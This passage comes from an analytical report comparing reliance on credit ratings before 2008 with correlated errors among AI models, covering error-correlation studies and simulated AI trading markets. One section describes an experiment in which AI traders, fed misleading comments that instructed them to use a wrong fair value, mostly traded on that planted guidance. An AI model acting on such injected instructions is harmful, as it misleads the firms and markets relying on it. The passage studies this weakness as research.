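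The firms that did better were sceptical of the ratings on complex securities and had staff who could assess the underlying loans. Some had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their positions or insure them while it was still affordable. Once the turmoil began, these firms were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what price it would fetch.

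Firms that did worse had "sometimes relied too passively" on rating agencies and pricing services. They kept valuing the most senior CDO tranches at or near face value, even though the mortgage securities behind them were visibly deteriorating. The supervisors found this striking because the same firms used much more sophisticated methods to judge credit risk elsewhere in their business.

The ratings also distorted VaR at some of the firms that later struggled. The senior tranches were too new to have a long price history, so these firms used the past volatility of AAA corporate bonds instead. Because those bonds had been very stable, VaR came out low. The error in the ratings thus passed into a second model that was supposed to measure risk separately.

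The comparison has limits. The Senior Supervisors Group described its findings as supervisory judgements, based mainly on discussions with the firms, and it finished its analysis while the turmoil was still under way. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money, so they may have been quicker to see good judgement in the others. Firms that did their own valuations may also have been better run. Some firms recognised the risks and accepted them, so better information might not have changed what they held.

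These differences still matter for the comparison with AI. The ratings gave all eleven firms the same information, but firms that checked it could reach a different conclusion and act on it well before the crisis. Smaller investors had fewer means to do this, and disagreeing with a downgrade did not change the capital requirement for anyone subject to a rating-based rule.

### Replacing the ratings with a single model

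The PIMCO estimates that replaced ratings in US insurers' capital rules covered securities backed by home loans. A year later, regulators also commissioned estimates from BlackRock, another asset manager, for securities backed by commercial mortgages. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, describe the new requirement as approximately

capital required = recorded value − (face value − expected loss)

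Suppose a security with a face value of $100 has a 5% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays in full, so its expected loss is $5. An insurer that records it at $100 needs $5 of capital, while one that has already written it down to $95 needs almost none. Yet either could lose its whole investment. The rule covers the model's expected loss but requires almost no capital for larger losses, which capital is normally meant to absorb.

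By 2012, the new rule required insurers to hold $3.73 billion in capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old rule. Becker and Opp found that the new estimates were no better than ratings at predicting defaults, so the reduction did not come from greater accuracy.

The new arrangement formally increased reliance on a single model, since the old rule had counted several agencies' ratings. But the agencies had agreed so closely that little variety was probably lost. The new arrangement also ended rating shopping for regulatory purposes, because the regulator chose and paid for the estimate. The same estimate could lead to different requirements at two insurers if they had recorded the security at different values.

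Insurers relied more on one model after the reform, but Becker and colleagues found that they became much less likely to sell mortgage securities after a downgrade, while they kept selling other downgraded assets. The capital requirement still rose in steps as the estimated loss increased, and life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just above a step than one just below it. Two such securities have almost the same expected loss, so the difference in sales is good evidence that insurers were responding to the capital requirement and not to new information about the loans.

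The reform created a different risk in what insurers bought. Becker and Opp found that insurers accumulated home-loan securities that PIMCO valued highly relative to their market price. If the market was right about some of them, insurers were selecting securities that PIMCO's model overvalued, much as CDO issuers could exploit errors in the rating agencies' models by testing deals on the agencies' software. Insurers also bought riskier new securities. In the two years before the reform, 92.5% of their purchases of new commercial mortgage securities were rated BBB or better, compared with 47% in the two years after. The share barely changed for corporate bonds, which remained under the old rule. By 2015, junk made up 34% of insurers' mortgage securities, up from 22% in 2009.

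## How often AI models make the same mistakes in tests

Everyone who relied on a credit rating received the same assessment, but firms that share an AI model each ask it their own questions, so researchers have to measure how similar the answers are. They mostly do this by giving the same test to many models, or to many copies of one model, and comparing the mistakes.

### The effective number of independent decision-makers

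Suppose N firms forecast the same price, and each forecast has an error with variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the firms' average error is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

For n firms with independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

This n is the effective number of independent decision-makers. For N = 100 firms with an error correlation of r = 0.5, n is 100/50.5, or about 2. For 1,000 firms it is still about 2, because n approaches 1/r as N grows.

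| Error correlation | 10 firms count as | 100 firms count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation between firms' errors matters when there are many firms. If the correlation between each pair is 0.1, the errors of a hundred firms cancel out only as much as those of fewer than ten independent firms would. Whether the firms then trade in the same direction still depends on their positions and limits.

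### Where the idea came from

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave the idea its standard form in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They imagined two employers who each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both. The employers choose in random order, so if both use the vendor, the second gets whoever is next on the list. If they rank separately, the second chooses from an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under certain conditions, even without a shock, each employer does better with the vendor's ranking whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people if neither used it.

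They also had the financial crisis in mind. They quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

The result depends on how the vendor makes its ranking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a vendor could combine many independent rankings into one. In its simulations, employers who shared a combined ranking did slightly better than employers who each had their own ranking.

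Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to firms whose systems are only similar, because they share training data or a foundation model. They mention in a footnote that Gensler had raised the same concern. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were unrelated. Systems trained on exactly the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples from the same source.

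The results for foundation models were mixed. In a test with photographs of celebrities, systems built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. Systems that shared a foundation model had more failures in common when developers left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they retrained the whole model for each task. These models are now old, but the experiment was an early sign that firms can share a model without getting the same results.

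### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of language models. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
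|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only about 2 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 5 points on HuggingFace. Also on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no connection between them.

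The effect of accuracy is worrying because banks will want the best models, but it could be partly due to the test questions. Good models get the easy questions right, so their shared errors may come mostly from questions with one very plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

More recent tests show similar agreement in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

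Agreement on wrong answers is only part of error correlation, which also depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question. The kind of mistake also matters in markets, because a firm that thinks a bond is too cheap can trade with one that thinks it is too expensive, even if both are wrong.

### Copies of one model in a market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when copies of a model trade while able to see one another's forecasts. Their main experiment used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the copies could buy shares in either. A formula raised an answer's price as copies bought its shares. Each copy saw the current price and bought only if it was more confident in its answer than the price implied.

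Copies of a model can give different answers because the software chooses words partly at random. Across four small models, the average error correlation between copies was still about 0.68, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies favoured the right answer on 67.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the market did no better than one copy but may not have done worse. Markets with 5 to 40 copies scored between 66% and 70%, with no upward trend as the number of copies grew.

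Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers that people or other models rate more highly. This step raised the correlation between copies of a model from the Allen Institute for AI from 0.56 to 0.80, and between copies of a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. Choosing words more randomly reduced the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy only slightly.

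The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the correlations are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions. Each trial had only 50 questions, and the models were much weaker than those a bank would buy in 2026. The result shows that adding copies does not always improve a forecast, but the figure of 1.4 may not carry over to other models.

### Forecasts of real events

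Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, even though each model came from a different company. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the maximum for any number of models with this correlation.

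However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who have nothing in common would also have correlated errors by this definition. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities completely at random between 0 and 1. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. The correlation between their errors is

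variance of outcome / (variance of outcome + variance of forecast) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

The three models were much more accurate than random numbers, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. But the example shows that we can learn little from 0.77 alone about how much their judgement has in common. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Individual people's errors on these same questions would be a better comparison.

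Spiro also tested whether AI errors had spread to the people forecasting on Metaculus. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the community's forecast moved slightly towards what the models later predicted. It also moved towards the truth, as expected when people learn more about an event. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining movement towards the models was small (a coefficient of 0.023) and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

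This is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The people on Metaculus were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow them. A junior analyst with an hour to write a report might be more willing to follow a model.

Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a bank that replaced its forecasters with AI might not introduce many new errors, but it could lose the few people who disagreed with the usual view.

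### How hard questions produce agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that findings of excess agreement depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Two of them helped start this line of research: Nikhil Garg worked on the study of language models by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring.

A common baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

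p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

This overlooks that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. On any given question, whether one model is right has no bearing on whether the other is.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test | Baseline from overall accuracy |
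|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% | 16% |
| Total agreement | 82% | 58% | 70% | 52% |

The models agree on 70% of the questions, compared with the 52% predicted by the baseline, and their error correlation is 0.375. Ten models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent models, even though they share nothing except the test.

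Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the data from both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly lower than expected. On HuggingFace, the excess shrank but didn't disappear. What remained seemed related to who had developed the models, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some genuine monoculture.

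Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real problem. If every model in a test has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions affected by that gap will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, though they probably share much of their design and training data. Correlations between them appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons, testing several baselines and including as varied a set of models as possible.

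The right baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement. A regulator estimating how often banks will be wrong together should count errors that models share because a question is hard, since joint errors do the same damage whatever their cause. The regulator should leave those errors out when deciding whether to make banks use different models, because a new model won't help with a question that is hard for every model. The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study partly faced this problem in the crisis, because faster-reacting models would also have understated their risk.

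The choice of baseline also matters for open-ended answers. An earlier study called language models an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because 25 of them seemed to produce only two kinds of metaphor about time. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also counted as highly similar by the earlier study's standard. The pairs that the earlier study had compared with its baseline still met that standard two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In a new set of 750 answers about time, about 80% compared it to a river, but the rest included many other metaphors.

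### Errors in the same direction

Numerical estimates help separate shared mistakes from the effect of question difficulty, because a hard question can lead one model to guess too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million answers by 15 freely available models to questions that call for a rough estimate. Errors by two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models.

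Part of this has the same cause as in Spiro's study. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, so the size of the true answer was enough to make their errors similar. After removing this trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. This is better evidence of shared misjudgement than a count of right and wrong answers, although badly constructed questions could have contributed to the correlation.

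Copies of the same model made similar errors because each model had a typical error on each question, which all its copies shared. The copies varied independently around that typical error. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced the error by only about 1.7%. When the copies discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread between them fell by 93%, but their typical error hardly changed. A manager who saw ten such agents agree after a discussion would have little reason to be more confident.

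### One model or many similar ones

Warnings about AI often don't distinguish between many firms using the same model and firms using different models that make similar mistakes. A rule requiring firms to choose different suppliers could help in the first case but would do much less in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is one of the most recent studies to measure error correlation both within one model and across different models. Its tests included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while the average for six different models of similar accuracy was 0.42. The table applies the formula to these correlations and to those from the two other studies that measured both.

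| Study | Correlation, same model | 100 firms count as | Correlation, different models | 100 firms count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Chen | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

In all three studies, different models shared fewer errors than copies of one model. But even if each of the hundred firms had its own model, the group would count as at most two or three independent forecasters. The test questions probably account for much of this overlap, since the two unrelated models in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.375. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images, with a correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families.

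Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by twenty firms with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. Some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of that 20% reflects shared error.

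The average correlation between models' errors also doesn't determine how often they all fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they all fail on one question in eight. But with the same error rates and correlations, they all fail on one question in four if the number of wrong models is always odd, and never all fail if it is always even.

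Chen found that all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Using the correlations between pairs of models, a Gaussian copula predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Chen points out that rating agencies had used the same method for CDOs. The method can underestimate how often mortgages all default together or models all fail together.

Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key or the grading program would mark every model wrong at once. The best model scored only about 84% on these problems, which is surprisingly low for 2026, so some of the 17 may be grading errors. Each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. Firms rarely give an AI model a list of possible answers that includes the right one, so multiple-choice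 tests may understate how often models fail together in practice.

Training several models separately helps with only some shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes between errors that come from randomness in training and errors that come from the data. Training again on the same data can correct errors from randomness, because another run may turn out differently, but it can't reliably correct errors from the data.

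Suppose one loan in a hundred belongs to an unusual type. A random set of 100 loans has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, in which case every model trained on the set would have no examples of it to learn from. If ten firms each collected their own 100 loans, the chance that all ten would miss the type is about 1 in 23,000. Separate data therefore protects firms much better than separate models trained on the same data, though it can't protect them from an event that has never happened.

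### What test questions leave out

In these tests, every model gets the same question, usually in the same words. A bank is more likely to ask about its own loans and positions, using its own data and instructions, which could make its answers differ from other banks'. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 2.0 independent forecasters instead of 1.6. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the instructions. Neither experiment used real firms' instructions or data, which might vary more than those in the experiments, or might be nearly the same because firms follow the same regulations and use the same consultants.

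Staff can also reject a model's answer, as some large banks did with credit ratings before the crisis. But human judgement doesn't always add variety. Griffin and Tang found that staff at one rating agency made CDO ratings more alike by overruling the model.

Such tests measure mistakes, but a market can also suffer when firms all act on the same correct signal. To assess this risk, researchers would need to measure how often models recommend the same action, including when the recommendation is sound.

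Averages over thousands of ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis. The VaR figures of large US banks seemed largely unrelated before 2007 but rose together during the crisis.

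## Whether simulated AI traders sell together

Tests can show that AI models make similar mistakes, but not whether those mistakes would lead to joint selling. To study that, researchers build artificial markets in which the traders' orders move the price. In May 2026, the survey *Agentic Trading* still listed the effect of many AI agents on a market as a critical gap in the evidence. Several simulations since then have led to different conclusions about herding, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about what the traders share.

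### Similar trades from different models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first measured how alike language models trade. Seven models each faced 64 scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys a share that is too cheap, so agreement on that point reveals little. The study therefore divided each trade into two parts:

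trade = λ × (fair value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares a model buys for each dollar of underpricing. If λ is 1.5 and a share is underpriced by $20, the first part is a purchase of 30 shares. A model that buys 34 has a remainder of 4.

The models' remainders in this test were related, so they would not fully cancel out even in a large group. The variance of the group's average remainder could not fall below about 0.010 however many models took part, compared with 0.021 for a single model. A large group of such models would therefore count as about two independent decision-makers.

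The remainders were also more alike for more capable models. Across all 21 pairs, a pair's average capability strongly predicted its correlation, whether the study measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with people's ratings of chatbots. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of similar behaviour.

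That conclusion is based on very little data. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but 21 pairs cover only seven models. Whichever model was left out, only three pairs shared a provider, which is far too few to rule out a provider effect.

The link with capability may also come from erratic answers by the weaker models. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If weak models answer erratically, their remainders will correlate poorly with those of other models, and correlation will appear to rise with capability even if the best models are no more alike than the middling ones. A test using only strong models would help settle this.

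The choice of baseline matters here too, as it did in Jo and colleagues' work on test questions. Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to mispricing, so if two models both reacted sensibly to a price trend, their remaining behaviour would still be correlated. They acknowledge that this remainder can include well-reasoned behaviour.

### Sound information and false information

In the same study, language models then traded with one another. Each simulated market had one stock, a market-maker, copies of one language model and some "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. Trading lasted 100 rounds, and in each round the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales. The stock's true value began at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds.

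As AI traders replaced random ones, the average gap between the share's price and its true value shrank steadily for all three models tested. The least capable model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, kept the price closest to the true value because it placed the largest orders for a given mispricing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, traded more cautiously and left a gap about 60% larger. Copies of one model all bought or sold together here, which made the price more accurate because they had a good estimate of the share's value.

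In another experiment, every trader also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were a harmless mixture, AI traders still priced the share better than random traders, although volatility rose with the number of AI traders. In the other condition, all eight comments said the fair-value figure was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the random-trader baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the share's true value, compared with 100% under the harmless comments.

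The size of this effect is weak evidence about real markets. The comments were deliberately misleading, unanimous and repeated every round, and they came with an instruction. Any trader who trusted them would have sold. The study did not compare the AI traders with human traders reading the same comments, and it ran each condition only three times, versus five in the first market experiment.

The shared error also came from the commentary, not the shared model. Ross and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix, where they divide the remainder into a part common to one family of models, a part common to everyone in the market and a part specific to each trader. Mixing model families reduces only the first part. Firms with different models could therefore still make the same error if they relied on the same news feed. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented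 LLM Agent Markets* similarly links herding to overlap in the documents that AI agents look up.

The simulated traders also made similar trades because of their starting holdings, rather than their judgement. They all started with the same cash and number of shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time, whichever model they used. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main thing that traders from different model families had in common.

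### Following other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve System economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd in the strict sense, which means setting aside their own information to copy others. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009.

In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They traded one at a time and could see the current price and all earlier trades. The price changed after each purchase or sale. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models and averaged the results.

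The experiment has two main versions. In one, the price-setter knows the traders have news, so the price already reflects everything earlier trades reveal, and traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the price-setter thinks there is only a 15% chance of any news and adjusts the price slowly. After a run of purchases, the asset may still be cheap enough to be worth buying, even for a trader with a bad signal.

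The table gives the share of decisions of each kind. The last column comes from a separate run in which the instructions told the models when copying others would be profitable.

| Decision | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain | AI told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one signal, otherwise don't trade | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
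| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| of which herding | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Without extra instructions, the AI traders never herded. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee therefore suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

The models avoided herding, but their explanations make this look less like good judgement. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 given a good signal and 30 given a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. It avoided herding because it ignored the information in the earlier trades. With that information included, the asset was worth 96 on average given a good signal and 83 given a bad one, so buying was right in both cases.

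A firm would have good reason to correct this mistake. Once the instructions specified when herding was profitable, the models' average expected profit in the version with uncertain news rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. The models still missed many opportunities, since herding would have been profitable in about 82% of their decisions. A real firm could not write such explicit instructions, because nobody in a real market knows for certain when the crowd is right.

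In a revised version with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated longer markets using these patterns of behaviour. Prices usually reached the true value fastest when traders herded for profit. But in a few runs the first signals were wrong, everyone copied the resulting trades, and the price ended up almost as far from the true value as it could be. A supervisor who looked only at typical results would miss these cases.

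Among the four models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, the share of decisions that followed the signal when the news was certain ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. When the experiment used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms had used the older model, this error would have made them all trade in the wrong direction without copying one another.

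The main experiment leaves out that kind of joint error because the computer gives each trader a separate signal. If the eight traders in a session have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, all eight will be wrong about once in 15,000 rounds. If eight firms have one AI model interpret the same news, and it is also right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong three times in ten. Hansen and Lee would not count this as herding, because every firm would be following its own signal. Their 2025 paper expressly excludes the risk that a shared model makes firms act alike, and they concede in the revision that using AI to interpret news could make traders' signals more similar.

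In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu points out that almost all the information an AI model has is public, so it isn't clear what private information it would have in a real market. Liu also notes that the human results are old and that people and AI will often make decisions together.

Other laboratory markets have given mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most AI traders kept prices near fundamental value in an experiment where people often create bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different language models behaved in a wide range of ways, and suggests that earlier markets may have looked stable because their traders were too alike. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders showed many human biases and acted on their expectations more directly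 than people do. If they also act more directly outside the laboratory, similar forecasts would lead to similar trades more often among AI agents than among human traders.

None of these results shows how AI traders would respond to one another in a panic. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows mathematically that agents can act alike without a common shock, just because they defer to one another more under stress.

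### Shared views and automatic rules

Kohli simulated something closer to a fire sale, with AI advisers that also apply risk rules to their clients' portfolios. The advisers are equations, not language models. Their clients hold shares in 20 large US companies. The share prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days, and also move in response to the advisers' own trades. In the main case, the advisers manage 5% of the market.

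The model has three channels through which the advisers can act alike:

- **Shared data and risk models.** All advisers estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula.
- **Shared views.** Advisers that use the same foundation model have similar opinions about which shares will do well, and different foundation models also partly agree.
- **Synchronised automation.** Risk rules run every day for every client, advisers trade at once, and clients consult them more often after large price moves.

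Half the clients have a volatility target, a rule that reduces their holdings when estimated volatility is too high:

share of normal holdings kept = target volatility / estimated volatility

The share can't exceed 100%. The estimate comes from the fast exponential model (decay factor 0.94) in the earlier VaR example, so a volatility target works much like a VaR limit. Thirty percent of clients also have a drawdown rule, which halves their holdings once they have lost more than 15% from their peak.

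Kohli calculates how similar the clients' views would be as

correlation = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

Here h is the share of an adviser's view that depends on the individual client, c is the correlation between different foundation models, and H is the chance that two clients have the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' results. H is 0.66, based on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of the market. The correlation between clients is then 0.49, so millions of clients count as about 2.0 independent investors. Even if every client had a different provider, the number would rise only to about 3.5.

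The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured. If 80% of each view depended on the client, the same formula would give about six independent investors. But Kohli's main result is that the number of independent investors hardly affects market-wide selling.

Kohli measured that selling by how far the advisers' own trades pushed the market down over five days, using the size of fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. At current provider shares, this fall was about 0.6% when advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It did not increase when more clients had the same provider.

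An adviser that prefers one company to another sells shares in the second to buy shares in the first. When many advisers agree, the prices of those two companies may move a lot, but the market as a whole barely moves. But a risk rule makes a client sell some of everything it holds. The next table shows how changes affected this tail selling when advisers managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
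|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | +0.2% |
| Advice that depends more on the client (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping advisers' trades on days of heavy trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| All three changes to trading and risk rules | −63% |

The figure for ten equal providers has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The combined changes to the automatic rules had no measurable cost for clients. Kohli also compared the AI advisers with older automated advisers that worked from the same views but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days. The AI advisers caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail selling as the older ones.

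Varied settings helped in Kohli's simulation but not in the earlier example, because Kohli varied more settings. The banks in that example used three exponential models that differed only in how fast their volatility estimates reacted, and they all sold on the same day. Kohli also varied the volatility targets and the losses that trigger sales, so some clients still had room under their limits when others had to sell.

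The weak effect of changing providers results partly from the model's assumptions. A provider affects only an adviser's views, while every client's risk rule uses the same volatility formula, so moving clients to other providers can't change the rules. Views also change each portfolio only modestly. If firms let a foundation model set their risk limits or decide when to leave the market, the choice of provider could matter much more. The simulation also has no investors who anticipate the advisers' sales, and such investors could limit the fall by buying or deepen it by selling first.

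### A fault at one provider

Kohli tested one case in which the choice of provider did matter. For five days, some advisers became wrongly pessimistic, as they might after misreading the news or receiving corrupted data. When this affected a provider with 80% of clients, the market fell by up to 1.05%. The fall was 0.67% when the provider had 40% of clients, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. A fault that reached every provider caused a fall of about 1.2%, regardless of how clients were divided among them.

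This result limits what we can conclude from comparing views and rules. The false pessimism was also a shared view, and it caused market-wide selling because it was about shares in general rather than which shares to choose. Ordinary differences of opinion about companies may do little harm to the market, but the regulators are warning about a model that is wrong about a whole market at a bad moment. Spreading clients across providers protects against such an error only if the other providers' models don't make it too.

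### Replaying 2008 and 2020

Kohli also replayed actual daily returns from several periods of stress and added AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The table gives the results for four of these periods.

| Period | Largest fall without advisers | Change in that fall | Largest fall caused by advisers at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 5.6% |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 6.0% |
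| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 17.8% | almost none | 2.1% |

The advisers did the most damage in 2020, when the pandemic caused shares to fall steeply within weeks. Volatility jumped, the risk rules forced the advisers to sell, and the market reached its lowest point before they had bought back. With all three changes to the automatic rules, the advisers deepened the fall by about 2.5 points instead of 8.6.

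In 2008 the advisers also sold heavily, and at one point pushed prices down by 6%. But they sold early in a long decline, and as volatility subsided, their rules let them buy again before share prices reached their lowest point. Their purchases slightly raised prices at the bottom, so they did not deepen the worst fall.

We can't infer from this that AI advisers would have made the 2008 crisis milder. The simulated clients have no lenders who could stop them from buying back, unlike the hedge funds and dealers that lost their repo funding in 2008. The simulated market also consists of large companies' shares, which are much easier to sell than mortgage securities were. And the real returns already include the effects of any forced selling at the time, which the replay treats as news about the companies.

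### How the designs compare

The three studies test different links in the chain from a shared model to damage to the system.

| | Ross and colleagues | Hansen and Lee | Kohli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | Language models | Language models | Equations |
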